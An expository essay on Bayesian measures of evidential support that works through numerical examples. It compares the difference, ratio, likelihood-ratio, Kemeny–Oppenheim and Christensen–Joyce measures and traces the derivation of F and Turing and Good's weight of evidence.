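# Degrees of evidential support: the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, its rivals and the argument from symmetry

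## Probability, evidence and the rival measures

A measure of evidential support is a formula that puts a number on how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. The measures compared here come from Bayesian confirmation theory, a branch of epistemology and philosophy of science that uses probability to describe how evidence bears on hypotheses. Bayesians agree that evidence supports a hypothesis when it raises the probability of that hypothesis, but they disagree about how to measure the rise. In 1952, the mathematician John Kemeny and the philosopher Paul Oppenheim derived one measure from conditions they thought any such measure should meet, and other writers have proposed several more. These measures differ in more than their units, because one can rank the evidence for a medical diagnosis above the evidence for a scientific theory while another ranks it below. When that happens,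 either at least one ranking is wrong or the two formulas measure different things.

### Conditional probability and Bayes' theorem

Let H be the hypothesis, E the evidence, and ¬H and ¬E their negations. P(H) is the prior, the probability of H without the evidence. P(H|E), read "the probability of H given E", is the posterior. By definition

P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E),

provided that P(E) is above zero. In other words, take the possibilities in which E is true and ask what share of them, weighted by probability, also make H true.

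The philosopher James Joyce gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003). H is the hypothesis that a randomly chosen American who was alive on January 1, 2000, died during that year. About 2.4 million of 275 million Americans did, so the prior, P(H), is about .009. E is the information that the person was at least 75. Of the 16.6 million people that old, 1.36 million died, so the posterior, P(H|E), is about .082. P(E|H), the share of the dead who were at least 75, is much higher at .57.

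Statisticians call P(E|H), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, a likelihood. Joyce thinks the word is unfortunate because in ordinary English it would suggest the probability of H. P(E|¬H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false, here about .056. Likelihoods are often easier to establish than posteriors. For example, a laboratory can measure how often a test is positive in people with a disease without knowing how common the disease is.

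Bayes' theorem connects the two directions:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E).

For comparing measures of support, its most useful form uses odds. The odds of H are P(H)/P(¬H), so a probability of .75 is odds of 3 to 1. Write the theorem once for H and once for ¬H, divide one line by the other, and P(E) cancels:

P(H|E)/P(¬H|E) = [P(H)/P(¬H)] × [P(E|H)/P(E|¬H)].

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. In the mortality example that ratio is .57/.056, so learning that the person was at least 75 multiplies the odds of death by about ten.

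### Firm and firmer

Joyce's other example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem*, is a drug test. Joe is a random member of a large population in which 3% of people use heroin. The test is positive for 95% of users and 10% of non-users, and Joe tests positive. How probable is it that he uses heroin?

The prior odds are 3 to 97 and the likelihood ratio is .95/.10, or 9.5, so the posterior odds are 28.5 to 97, a probability of .227. Of 10,000 people, 300 are users and 285 of them test positive, as do 970 of the 9,700 non-users. The positive result makes Joe's heroin use more than seven times as probable as before, but he is still much more likely to be innocent than not.

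Whether the test confirms that Joe uses heroin depends on what "confirm" means. Rudolf Carnap, whose *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) shaped much of this literature, distinguished two senses of the verb, to make a hypothesis firm and to make it firmer. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, traces the modern Bayesian account of confirmation back at least to that distinction, which Carnap drew in the 1962 edition. Absolute confirmation, or firmness, is the probability of H given E, P(H|E). Incremental confirmation, or support, is how far E raises or lowers the probability of H. Joe's positive result strongly supports the hypothesis that he uses heroin, but that hypothesis remains weakly confirmed in the absolute sense. The result also counts against his innocence, which still has a probability of .773.

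Maher (2005), in *Confirmation Theory*, gives a more extreme example. If a fair coin lands heads on its first toss, the probability that it will land heads on every one of 1,000 tosses doubles but remains extremely small. Nobody would ordinarily say that the first toss had confirmed the hypothesis of 1,000 heads. Maher concludes that the everyday word "confirm" matches neither concept, though he thinks both are worth studying and are probably ingredients of the everyday concept.

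The two concepts also obey different rules. Toss the coin twice, and compare "heads then tails" with "heads then heads". Each starts at 1/4, and a first toss of heads lifts each to 1/2. The same evidence supports two hypotheses that cannot both be true, which is perfectly in order for support. For absolute confirmation it is impossible, if the threshold for counting as confirmed is a probability above one half, because two incompatible hypotheses can't both be more probable than not. Maher argues that Carl Hempel, whose work of the 1940s founded the modern study of confirmation, laid down some principles that hold only for support and others that hold only for absolute confirmation. Carnap was not tidy about it either. Franz Huber, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction*, points out that Carnap used the absolute notion when he assigned degrees and the incremental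 one when he asked simply whether E confirms H. (Huber also rejects the charge that Hempel muddled the two concepts, so the history is less settled than Maher's account suggests.)

The rival measures all quantify incremental support. There is little to argue about for absolute confirmation, since the posterior probability already measures it.

### What the probabilities mean

A probability can be a physical fact or something closer to a judgment, and you can't tell which from the formulas. Maher gives the example of a coin that you know has either two heads or two tails, but you don't know which. "One half" and "either 0 or 1, but I don't know which" are both good answers to the question of how probable it is that the coin lands heads. The second answer concerns physical probability, which depends on how the coin is made. Confirmation theorists mostly want the kind in the first answer, because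 a scientific theory doesn't come out true in a certain proportion of trials.

On the more popular of the two main accounts of that kind of probability, P(H) is somebody's degree of belief in H, or credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* introduces the idea with a speaker who strongly believes that she is alive, is fairly confident of living until her next conference talk, and is less confident that the talk will go well. On this account, support is relative to a person, so if our priors differ, E may support H a great deal for you and hardly at all for me. Some Bayesians allow any priors that obey the laws of probability, while others add constraints, in the extreme case until only one prior probability function is permissible.

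Carnap's own account was the logical one, on which P(H|E) is something like partial implication. If E entails H, the value is 1, and lesser values express how far E goes toward entailing H. The value depends on the meanings of the sentences, not on anyone's state of mind. To get numbers, Carnap assigned weights to the possible ways the world could be, as described in a simple formal language. Huber gives the smallest interesting case, which has three individuals and one property. Carnap's preferred method gives equal weight to the four hypotheses about how many of the three have the property, then splits each hypothesis's weight equally among the arrangements that fit it. Before any observation, the third individual has probability 1/2 of having the property. Once the first two turn out to have it, the probability rises to 3/4. If Carnap had instead given equal weight to all eight arrangements,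 the probability would have stayed at 1/2 no matter what anyone observed about the first two. That is a good reason to avoid the second method, but it also shows how strongly the result depends on a choice of weights that logic alone doesn't obviously dictate. Many philosophers now regard the difficulties of the logical account as insurmountable, according to Vincenzo Crupi's entry on confirmation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

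For most of the argument about measures, P can be read as either a logical probability or a degree of belief. The choice matters most for evidence that people already have. Astronomers knew about the anomalous motion of Mercury's orbit for more than half a century before Einstein explained it in 1915. If P is a physicist's current degree of belief, then P(E) = 1, the posterior equals the prior, and the anomaly gives general relativity no support. Clark Glymour made this "problem of old evidence" famous. Eagle replies that one should assess support with a probability function that does not yet treat E as settled. Carnap's logical probabilities already meet this condition. Someone who sticks to degrees of belief has to ask what the physicist would have believed without knowing E, which is less clear.

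### Relevance measures and ordinal equivalence

A relevance measure is a formula that is positive when E raises the probability of H, negative when E lowers it, and zero when E makes no difference. The table gives the six that matter most here. All six assume that H and E have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and they have no separate term for background knowledge, which is built into P.

| Measure | Formula | What it compares |
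|---|---|---|
| Difference measure, d | P(H\|E) − P(H) | Posterior and prior, by subtraction |
| Ratio measure, r | log [P(H\|E) / P(H)] | Posterior and prior, by division |
| Log-likelihood ratio, l | log [P(E\|H) / P(E\|¬H)] | The two likelihoods, by division |
| Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, F | [P(E\|H) − P(E\|¬H)] / [P(E\|H) + P(E\|¬H)] | The two likelihoods, on a scale from −1 to 1 |
| Christensen–Joyce measure, s | P(H\|E) − P(H\|¬E) | The probability of H with E and with ¬E |
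| Carnap's relevance measure | P(H and E) − P(H)P(E) | The probability of H and E together, and what it would be if they were independent |

Eells and Fitelson (2000), in *Measuring Confirmation and Evidence*, call d the most standard of the measures. The statistician I. J. Good championed l, Peter Milne defended r, and David Christensen and Joyce independently proposed s in 1999. Other candidates include the Z measure, which divides the change in the probability of H by the largest change possible in that direction.

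All six formulas have the same sign in every case. The prior P(H) is a weighted average of P(H|E) and P(H|¬E), with weights P(E) and P(¬E), so if P(H|E) is above the prior, P(H|¬E) must be below it. So d, r and s are positive in the same cases. The other three are positive in those cases too because, by Bayes' theorem, E raises the probability of H exactly when E is more probable given H than given ¬H. A Bayesian who wants to know only whether E supports H can therefore use any row of the table.

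Even when we compare degrees of support, some differences between formulas don't matter. Two measures are ordinally equivalent if they rank every pair of cases the same way, even if they give different numbers, as metres and feet do for heights. F and l are ordinally equivalent because both increase with the likelihood ratio L, with F = (L − 1)/(L + 1) and l = log L. F reaches 1 when E entails H and −1 when E refutes it, while l goes to +∞ and −∞ in those cases. Since the two rankings are the same, any argument for one is an argument for the other. The logarithms in r and l move the neutral point from 1 to 0 without changing the order.

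### Four cases, five orders

No other two measures in the table are ordinally equivalent. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, show this with four made-up cases, each with its own hypothesis and evidence. Eight measures rank the cases in eight different orders. The values for the measures discussed here are as follows, with r and l shown before taking logarithms.

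| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Order, strongest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, P(H) | .02 | .15 | .50 | .70 | |
| Posterior, P(H\|E) | .32 | .48 | .75 | .98 | |
| P(E) | .03 | .01 | .65 | .52 | |
| d | .30 | .33 | .25 | .28 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| P(H\|E)/P(H), for r | 16 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| P(E\|H)/P(E\|¬H), for l | 23.1 | 5.2 | 3 | 21 | 1, 4, 2, 3 |
| F | .92 | .68 | .50 | .91 | 1, 4, 2, 3 |
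| s | .31 | .33 | .71 | .58 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| Carnap's relevance measure | .009 | .003 | .16 | .15 | 3, 4, 1, 2 |

In case 4, the evidence cuts the chance that the hypothesis is false from .30 to .02, so the hypothesis goes from fairly probable to nearly certain. This is very strong evidence by l and F, but it ranks third by d and last by r.

Case 4 scores low under d because the prior is already high. A probability can't exceed 1, so d can't exceed 1 − P(H), which here is .30. The evidence scores .28. Even conclusive proof of the hypothesis would have scored only .30, less than the .33 of case 2, where the evidence leaves the hypothesis slightly more likely false than true. A defender of d can accept this result, because d measures how much the evidence raises your confidence, and if you are already 70% confident, no evidence can raise it by more than 30 percentage points.

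The ratio measure r also has a ceiling, and a more severe one. P(H|E)/P(H) can't exceed 1/P(H), which is 50 in case 1 and about 1.43 in case 4. This favours hypotheses with low priors, because their probabilities can be multiplied by more. Even a proof in case 4 would have scored only 1.43, less than the 1.5 for case 3, where the probability goes from .50 to .75. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio equals P(E|H)/P(E), which is .975/.65 in case 3 and .728/.52 in case 4, about the same. The ratio doesn't separately measure how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false, and that probability is about .33 in case 3 but only about .03 in case 4.

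The measure l captures that comparison. It tracks the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds, which have no upper limit. In case 1, the long shot, the odds go from 1:49 to 8:17, a factor of about 23. In case 4, the near-certainty, they go from 7:3 to 49:1, a factor of 21. These two cases are therefore almost level under l, although r puts them at opposite ends of its order. In case 3 the odds only triple, from 1:1 to 3:1, so l ranks it last.

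Then s turns things upside down and puts case 3 on top. The reason is that it compares E with ¬E, and leaves the prior out of the comparison. In case 3 the evidence was to be expected, with a probability of .65. Had it failed to appear, the probability of the hypothesis would have collapsed from .50 to about .04. In case 2 the evidence was a rarity, and its absence would have left the hypothesis at .147, practically where it started. A great deal hangs on whether E is true in case 3, and s is large when a great deal hangs on E. The algebra is short. Because the prior is an average of P(H|E) and P(H|¬E),

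s = d / P(¬E).

With the prior and posterior fixed, s therefore grows as E becomes more probable, while d, r and l stay the same. Carnap's relevance measure equals d × P(E), so it also grows with P(E). It ranks cases 3 and 4 in the same order as s, and reverses the order of cases 1 and 2 because the evidence in case 2 had only a 1% chance of being true.

Whether a measure depends on P(E) depends on what is held fixed. If the prior and posterior probabilities of H are fixed, s varies with P(E), while d, r and l do not. If P(H|E) and P(H|¬E) are fixed instead, the prior approaches P(H|E) as P(E) rises toward 1, so d, r and l shrink toward zero while s stays the same. In this second sense, Huber lists s as the exception among these measures, the one on which evidence does not provide less support when it is more probable beforehand.

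### Where the measures agree

Still, d, r and l rank many pairs of cases the same way. If two cases have the same prior, all three measures give the higher score to the one with the higher posterior. They therefore always give the same ranking of two pieces of evidence by how much each supports a given hypothesis.

The Christensen–Joyce measure, s, and Carnap's relevance measure can disagree with the other measures even about which of two pieces of evidence better supports the same hypothesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayes’ Theorem* observe. For example, a hypothesis has a prior of .50. One piece of evidence, with a probability of .10, would raise it to .80, and another, with a probability of .65, would raise it to .75. Both s and Carnap's measure give the second a higher score, although the first would leave the hypothesis more probable. Joyce takes this as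 a sign that neither measure captures incremental support, even though he helped propose s. He still thinks the difference between P(H|E) and P(H|¬E), which s measures, is an important evidential relation in its own right.

The measures d, r and l therefore disagree only when comparing hypotheses with different priors, and they can do so over a single piece of evidence. Joyce imagines a school mathematics exam. About 13% of the students have taken geometry and 70% have taken algebra, with some overlap. When a student passes, the probability that she took geometry rises from .13 to .24, and the probability that she took algebra rises from .70 to .996, since almost nobody passes without it. By r, her pass supports geometry more, with a ratio of 1.88 against 1.42, and the most that algebra could have scored was 1.43. By l, it supports algebra far more, because the odds on algebra rise by a factor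 of 106 while the odds on geometry roughly double. Here d gives the same ranking as l, but the two can differ. In another of Joyce's invented examples, learning that an employee is a man raises the probability that he is well paid from .22 to .40 and the probability that he has a cushy job from .04 to .12. By d, the evidence supports the hypothesis about pay more. But the odds on the cushy job rise by a factor of 3.4, against 2.4 for the odds on good pay, so l gives the opposite ranking.

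## Kemeny and Oppenheim's derivation of a measure of factual support

One way to choose among these formulas is to first list the conditions a measure of support should meet, then look for a formula that meets them all. Kemeny and Oppenheim (1952), in *Degree of Factual Support*, did this for what they called an "intuitive concept", the degree to which the known facts support a hypothesis. Kemeny seems to have done most of the work. According to a note in the paper, Oppenheim mainly contributed some of the fundamental ideas.

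Oppenheim had worked on confirmation since the early 1940s with Carl Hempel and the logician Olaf Helmer. In *A Purely Syntactical Definition of Confirmation*, Hempel (1943) wrote that the problem of defining confirmation in logical terms arose from his work with Oppenheim on broader issues of confirmation. Helmer and Oppenheim published a definition of degree of confirmation in 1945. In 1950, Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* identified degree of confirmation with the conditional probability P(H|E).

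Branden Fitelson's encyclopedia article *Inductive Logic* presents the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure as an alternative to Carnap's, built within Carnap's own framework of logical probability. It also gives an example of what is wrong with P(H|E) as a measure of support. Fred Fox, who is male, has been taking birth control pills for the past year. The probability that he isn't pregnant, given the pills, is very high, but it was just as high without them. The pills are therefore no evidence that he isn't pregnant, and a measure of support should assign them zero. Carnap accepted the importance of this kind of relevance in his 1962 edition, after criticism from Karl Popper. Fitelson, in *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*, finds it strange that Carnap did not cite Kemeny and Oppenheim there.

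### Factual support and credibility

Kemeny and Oppenheim used F for factual support and C for credibility, which is absolute confirmation. A footnote in *Degree of Factual Support* illustrates the difference with general relativity before 1919, when astronomers observed starlight bending near the Sun. The theory entails that light bends in a gravitational field, so if physicists gave the theory a credibility of 80%, they had to give the bending at least 80%. But nobody had yet observed the bending, so Kemeny and Oppenheim conclude that the evidence gave the theory much more factual support than it gave the bending.

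Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the prior of the theory is .2, the prior of bending without the theory is .3, and the prior of no bending is .5. Suppose also that the evidence has a probability of .9 if the theory is true and .3 otherwise. For the theory, F is (.9 − .3)/(.9 + .3), or .5. The evidence has a probability of .54 given bending and .3 given no bending, so F for the bending is only .29. The posteriors are in the opposite order, .43 for the theory and .64 for the bending.

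The bending gets some support in this version, because it happens in every case in which the theory is true. Kemeny and Oppenheim make the stronger claim that no observation before 1919 supported it. This is right if it means that nobody had tested the bending directly. But for F to be exactly zero, the evidence would have to count against bending without relativity by just enough to cancel the support that comes through the theory. Their main point doesn't depend on F being exactly zero.

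The footnote also explains that physicists found the theory highly credible because of its factual support and other considerations, of which simplicity was the most important in this case. The bending was then credible because the theory was. F therefore measures only one of the things that make a hypothesis credible, which is presumably why Kemeny and Oppenheim called it "factual" support.

### The conditions

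In *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, Eells and Fitelson (2002) count twelve conditions of adequacy in the 1952 paper, including hypothesis symmetry. Crupi and colleagues find an early statement of logicality among the twelve. The list below is reconstructed from these later accounts and does not follow Kemeny and Oppenheim's numbering or order of theorems. It includes those two conditions and other properties of F, which any set of conditions sufficient to derive F must imply.

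Write p for P(E|H) and q for P(E|¬H).

The sign condition requires support to be positive when p is greater than q, negative when p is less than q, and zero when they are equal, so F has to be a relevance measure.

*Bounds.* Support runs from −1 to 1. This is a convention, and a scale from −100 to 100 would do as well.

*Entailment and refutation.* Support is 1 when E entails H and −1 when E entails ¬H. Fitelson later named this condition logicality. Suppose a fair die shows a six. This entails both that the number is even and that it is at least two. Under logicality both hypotheses score 1. Under d the first scores 1/2 and the second only 1/6, because "at least two" was already very probable.

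Entailment here is a little broader than in pure logic, because Kemeny and Oppenheim allow for what they call dependency-postulates, which record logical connections between the terms of the language. If one postulate is that nothing is both red and green all over, then "this is red all over" entails "this is not green all over".

Logicality on its own is weaker than it looks if it requires only that no evidence score higher than a proof. Crupi and colleagues mention a crude measure that gives 1 to every case of support, −1 to every case of counter-support and 0 to irrelevance. That measure meets this requirement, even though it scores the weakest supporting evidence as high as a proof. F also scores every proof strictly higher than any evidence that falls short of proof.

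Hypothesis symmetry requires that E support H exactly as much as it counts against ¬H. Eells and Fitelson accept this condition because ¬H loses whatever probability H gains, and they say that Kemeny and Oppenheim's reasons for it are similar.

Once the likelihoods p and q are fixed, the prior of H makes no difference to support. For example, the support that a positive drug test gives to the hypothesis that someone uses drugs depends on how often users and non-users test positive, but not on how common drug use is.

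Adding an irrelevant fact to the evidence leaves support unchanged. If the laboratory that reports Joe's drug test result also reports that somebody tossed a coin and got heads, the coin toss doesn't change how strongly the report supports the hypothesis that Joe uses heroin.

### From the conditions to the formula

Three independent numbers, which we can take to be p, q and the prior P(H), determine the probabilities of H, E and their combinations. So a measure that depends only on these probabilities is a function of those three numbers.

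The first and most important choice in the derivation is to drop the prior. The conditions on sign, bounds, entailment and negation do not require this, because the Z measure meets all four and still varies with the prior. With p = .9 and q = .3, Z is .17 if the prior is .1 and .64 if the prior is .9. Deriving F therefore requires another premise that rules out this variation, for example that support depends only on the likelihoods.

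That still leaves many functions of p and q. The philosopher Robert Nozick, for instance, proposed the plain difference p − q in 1981. But adding irrelevant evidence can shrink this difference. If the likelihoods are again .9 and .3, adding the irrelevant coin toss to the evidence halves them to .45 and .15. Nozick's measure then falls from .6 to .3, although the support should not have changed.

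A coin with a different bias would multiply both likelihoods by some other number c, and support should still stay the same. So the function f must satisfy

f(cp, cq) = f(p, q).

Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous of degree zero. (*Degree of Factual Support* defines the general notion in a footnote: a function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying its arguments by c multiplies its value by c to the power k.) Any two pairs of likelihoods with the same ratio differ only by a common factor, so f must give them the same value. It therefore depends only on the likelihood ratio, L = p/q. This step assumes that we can always add a coin with whatever bias we need, which is a harmless idealization in most applications but not a truth of logic.

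We also need support to increase with L. This follows if evidence that gives a hypothesis a higher posterior also gives it more support, because the posterior odds are the prior odds times L. Fitelson writes that everyone who has worked on probabilistic confirmation seems to accept a version of this principle that allows ties. Carnap's relevance measure and s violate it, and Joyce objected to them for that reason.

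Any measure that meets the conditions stated so far ranks cases by their likelihood ratios, as l does.

The numbers are not settled, though. One simple way to get them is to look for a fraction whose top and bottom are each a weighted sum of the likelihoods:

F = (αp + βq) / (γp + δq).

If E entails H, then q = 0 and F = α/γ, which has to be 1, so γ = α. If E refutes H, then p = 0 and F = β/δ, which has to be −1, so δ = −β. If E is irrelevant, then p = q and the top of the fraction has to be zero, so β = −α. Put these together, cancel α, and the result is

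F = (p − q) / (p + q).

Hypothesis symmetry follows without having been assumed in this last step, since swapping H and ¬H swaps p and q and reverses the sign of F.

Simplicity is the only reason to prefer that form of fraction. The formula (p² − q²)/(p² + q²) also gives 1 for entailment, −1 for refutation and 0 for irrelevance. It satisfies hypothesis symmetry, depends only on L, and ranks all cases in the same order as F. With likelihoods of .9 and .3 it gives .8, where F gives .5. The cube of F also meets all these conditions, and gives .125. So the claim that some evidence supports a hypothesis to degree .5 is meaningful only relative to a choice of formula, while the claim that it gives more support than some other evidence is meaningful without one.

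### How F behaves

With likelihoods of .9 and .3, F is .6/1.2, or .5, at every prior. The other measures vary:

| Prior, P(H) | Posterior, P(H\|E) | d | P(H\|E)/P(H), for r | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | .25 | .15 | 2.5 | .5 |
| .50 | .75 | .25 | 1.5 | .5 |
| .90 | .96 | .06 | 1.07 | .5 |

F equals the posterior probability of H minus that of ¬H when the two have equal priors. In the middle row, both priors are .50 and the evidence changes them to .75 and .25, a difference of .5. In general, equal priors give posteriors of p/(p + q) for H and q/(p + q) for ¬H, and the first minus the second is F.

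An F of .5 is compatible with very different posteriors, as the second column of the table shows, so F is not a degree of partial entailment in the way that Carnap's P(H|E) is. Fitelson thinks that no measure of incremental support can match Carnap's in this respect except at the two ends of the scale, and he credits Kemeny and Oppenheim with similar remarks.

Divide the top and bottom of F by q, and it becomes (L − 1)/(L + 1), the form that links it to l. With natural logarithms, L is e to the power l. Substitute that, then divide top and bottom by e to the power l/2:

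F = (e^(l/2) − e^(−l/2)) / (e^(l/2) + e^(−l/2)) = tanh(l/2).

The last expression is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest in the middle. Because the curve always rises, F and l always rank cases in the same order of strength. In the running example, L is 3 and l is about 1.10, and the hyperbolic tangent of half of l is .5, the value of F.

The curve flattens toward its ends, so F gives similar values to strong pieces of evidence even when their likelihood ratios differ greatly. A likelihood ratio of 100 gives an F of .980 and a ratio of 1,000 gives .998. The corresponding values of l, 4.6 and 6.9, differ much more.

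This affects how evidence adds up. Suppose that a second piece of evidence also has likelihoods of .9 and .3, and that it is independent of the first both when H is true and when H is false. The likelihood ratios multiply, 3 × 3 = 9, so l simply doubles to 2.20. But F goes from .5 to .8, since it can't go to 1 without proof. The general rule for two such pieces of evidence is

F(both) = (F₁ + F₂) / (1 + F₁F₂).

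Physicists will recognize the rule for adding velocities in special relativity, with certainty in the place of the speed of light.

The two scales can rank experiments differently when support is averaged. For example, one experiment might be equally likely to yield evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 or irrelevant evidence, while another always yields evidence with a ratio of 5. The average of l is higher for the first (2.30 against 1.61), but the average of F is higher for the second (.67 against .49). Ordinal equivalence guarantees only that the scales give the same result in single comparisons of strength. A scientist who wants to know which experiment will give more support on average has to choose between the scales, and the conditions that fix the ranking of individual pieces of evidence don't settle that choice.

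### What the derivation proves

The derivation proves that if a measure of support should meet these conditions, then it should rank cases as F does. How much this result matters depends on who accepts the conditions. The table shows which conditions each measure meets. It omits the condition on sign, which all the measures meet, and the bounds, which are a convention.

| Measure | Proof ranks highest and refutation lowest | H and ¬H get opposite scores | No effect of the prior when likelihoods are fixed | No effect of irrelevant additions |
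|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and l | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Z | yes | yes | no | yes |
| d | no | yes | no | yes |
| r | no | no | no | yes |
| Nozick's p − q | no | yes | yes | no |
| s | no | yes | no | no |
| Carnap's relevance measure | no | yes | no | no |

A defender of d can accept this table, because d measures a change in confidence, which depends on the confidence a person had before. The premise that the prior makes no difference assumes exactly what is in dispute, and so does the premise that every proof gets the same score. Although the derivation is valid, it therefore gives the defender no reason to abandon d.

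I. J. Good and later writers try to supply that reason by arguing for the likelihood ratio from other premises, but Kemeny and Oppenheim already have a decent reply, which is that their conditions have a motivation that doesn't depend on F. In the example of Joe's drug test, with likelihoods of .95 and .10, F is .81 for a positive result, and the laboratory can work that out without knowing anything about Joe. The value of d for the same result is .20 if 3% of the population use heroin, .50 if 30% do, and .09 if 90% do. These values correctly measure how much one should change one's mind. But the test itself is no better or worse in one population than in another, and people with different priors can agree about how good it is. They need a measure that separates what the evidence contributes from what they already believed.

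Logicality also has its own motivation. If a measure of support is to extend deductive logic to weaker arguments, it should give all valid arguments the maximum value, because a proof is equally valid whether its conclusion is probable or surprising.

This reply shows that F measures something meaningful, but it doesn't show that d fails to do so. A defender of d can therefore accept the whole reply except the claim that only F should be called a measure of support.

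The reply is also stronger for drug tests than for scientific theories. A laboratory can test non-users and count the positives. But the negation of general relativity covers many alternative theories, so the probability of the evidence given that general relativity is false is an average over those theories, weighted by how probable each one is. Suppose the main hypothesis gives the evidence a probability of .9, and there are just two alternatives, which give it .5 and .1. If the alternatives are equally probable, q is .3 and F is .5. If the first is three times as probable as the second, q is .4 and F drops to .38. If the second is three times as probable as the first, F rises to .64. So although the prior of H has no effect on F, the priors of its competitors do, and people can disagree about those too. In *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*, Joseph Halpern and Riccardo Pucella criticize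 l for handling only the contest between a hypothesis and its negation, and they look for a measure that can handle several competing hypotheses at once.

The weaker and less contentious conditions on sign, entailment and refutation don't single out F, so the derivation depends on the premise about the prior. *Inductive Logic* uses only these three conditions and finds that, of the measures proposed up to then, only F and its ordinal equivalents satisfy them. Fitelson calls this "historical uniqueness" and distinguishes it from a proof that no other formula could pass. Crupi and colleagues later pointed out that Z passes as well, even with the added requirement that a higher posterior for the same hypothesis means more support.

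Good and Milne later tried to prove mathematical uniqueness using strong continuity assumptions, roughly that the measure varies smoothly and that probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1. Fitelson objects that these assumptions have no intuitive connection with what anyone wants from a measure of support, and would rather wait for further conditions that do. Milne's proof also yields r rather than l.

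## The later case for the likelihood ratio

Kemeny and Oppenheim's derivation will persuade only those who already think that the prior should make no difference to support. Later defenders of the likelihood ratio have tried to give reasons for this view. Some come from practice, first in wartime codebreaking and more recently in forensic science, and others from new sets of axioms.

### Weight of evidence

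Early in the Second World War, Alan Turing devised a statistical attack on the Naval Enigma, the German navy's cipher machine. Its operators arranged three wheels chosen from eight, which gave 336 possibilities. This was too many for the machines that tested settings at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Turing's pencil-and-paper method, Banburismus, could identify the right-hand wheel and so cut the possibilities to 42. It used a running score, as Zabell (2023) explains in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*. Each score was the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, because adding logarithms is easier than multiplying ratios.

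Turing called the likelihood ratio the "factor in favour" of a hypothesis, meaning the factor by which the evidence multiplies its odds. I. J. Good, his main statistical assistant in 1941, told him that this was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem. Good recalls in *Weight of Evidence* that Turing replied, "I suppose so." The logarithm of the factor is the weight of evidence. With logarithms to base 10, its unit was the ban, named after the town of Banbury, where the score sheets came from. A deciban is a tenth of a ban, and evidence of that weight multiplies the odds by about 5/4. Good (1979) estimates in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* that a deciban or half a deciban is about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that human intuition can detect.

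Good illustrates the method with a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one-third of the time. A six is twice as probable if the die is loaded, so each six scores about 3 decibans for loading. Any other number is only 4/5 as probable if the die is loaded, so it scores about −1. Ten sixes in twenty throws therefore score about 20 decibans, which multiplies the odds on loading by roughly 100. The prior odds enter only at the end, when odds of 1 to 100 would become about even.

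Good called l the "weight of evidence" and devoted a chapter to it in his 1950 book, *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. His wartime work was still secret, so he compared Turing's unit to the decibel and did not mention Banbury.

Good also offers a derivation from two assumptions. The first is that the weight of evidence depends only on P(E|H) and P(E|¬H). In a trial, he can't see what could matter except the probability of the evidence given guilt and its probability given innocence. The second is that the posterior depends only on the weight and the prior. We also assume that, for a given prior, more weight always means a higher posterior. If two pairs of likelihoods have the same ratio, and H has the same prior in both cases, then the posteriors are equal by Bayes' theorem, so the weights must be equal too. Weight therefore depends only on the likelihood ratio.

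Good's assumption about guilt and innocence still excludes the prior from the start, so a defender of d can reject the assumption. Good objects that d gives the same score to a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 and a rise from 3/4 to 1, although the second amounts to proof. He adds that a rise from .9 to 1.15, which is impossible, would also score 1/4. The impossible case is a poor objection, since d is never applied to such a rise. The comparison with proof is more serious, but it depends on logicality, which d's defenders don't accept.

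### Adding up evidence

The running score at Bletchley worked because l is additive. Suppose that E₁ and E₂ are independent given H and also given ¬H. Then

P(E₁ and E₂|H) = P(E₁|H) × P(E₂|H),

and the same equation holds with ¬H in place of H. Divide the equation for H by the equation for ¬H, and the likelihood ratio for both items together is the product of their separate likelihood ratios. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

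l(both) = l(E₁) + l(E₂).

The earlier rule for combining values of F follows from this. The likelihood ratio L equals (1 + F)/(1 − F), so multiplying two ratios and converting the result back to F gives

F(both) = [(1 + F₁)(1 + F₂) − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)] / [(1 + F₁)(1 + F₂) + (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)].

The top simplifies to 2(F₁ + F₂) and the bottom to 2(1 + F₁F₂), so the result is (F₁ + F₂)/(1 + F₁F₂).

The other measures behave differently. Suppose H starts with a probability of .50 and two such independent items arrive, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. The first raises the probability to .75 and the second to .90. The table scores each item by the change it makes to that probability when it arrives.

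| Measure | First item, .50 to .75 | Second item, .75 to .90 |
|---|---|---|
| d | .25 | .15 |
| P(H\|E)/P(H), for r | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Z | .5 | .6 |
| Likelihood ratio, for l | 3 | 3 |
| F | .5 | .5 |

The second item counts for less than the first by d and r, but for more by Z. If the items are reports from two equally reliable witnesses who have not spoken to each other, the testimony of whoever speaks first counts for more by d.

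But d is additive in a weaker sense. The two scores of .25 and .15 add up to .40, the whole rise from .50 to .90. Good acknowledges that d and r both have this property. They lack the stronger property that lets the codebreakers score each item without knowing what the others have already shown. On its own, the second item would have scored .25 under d, and adding two scores of .25 to the initial .50 would give a probability of 1.

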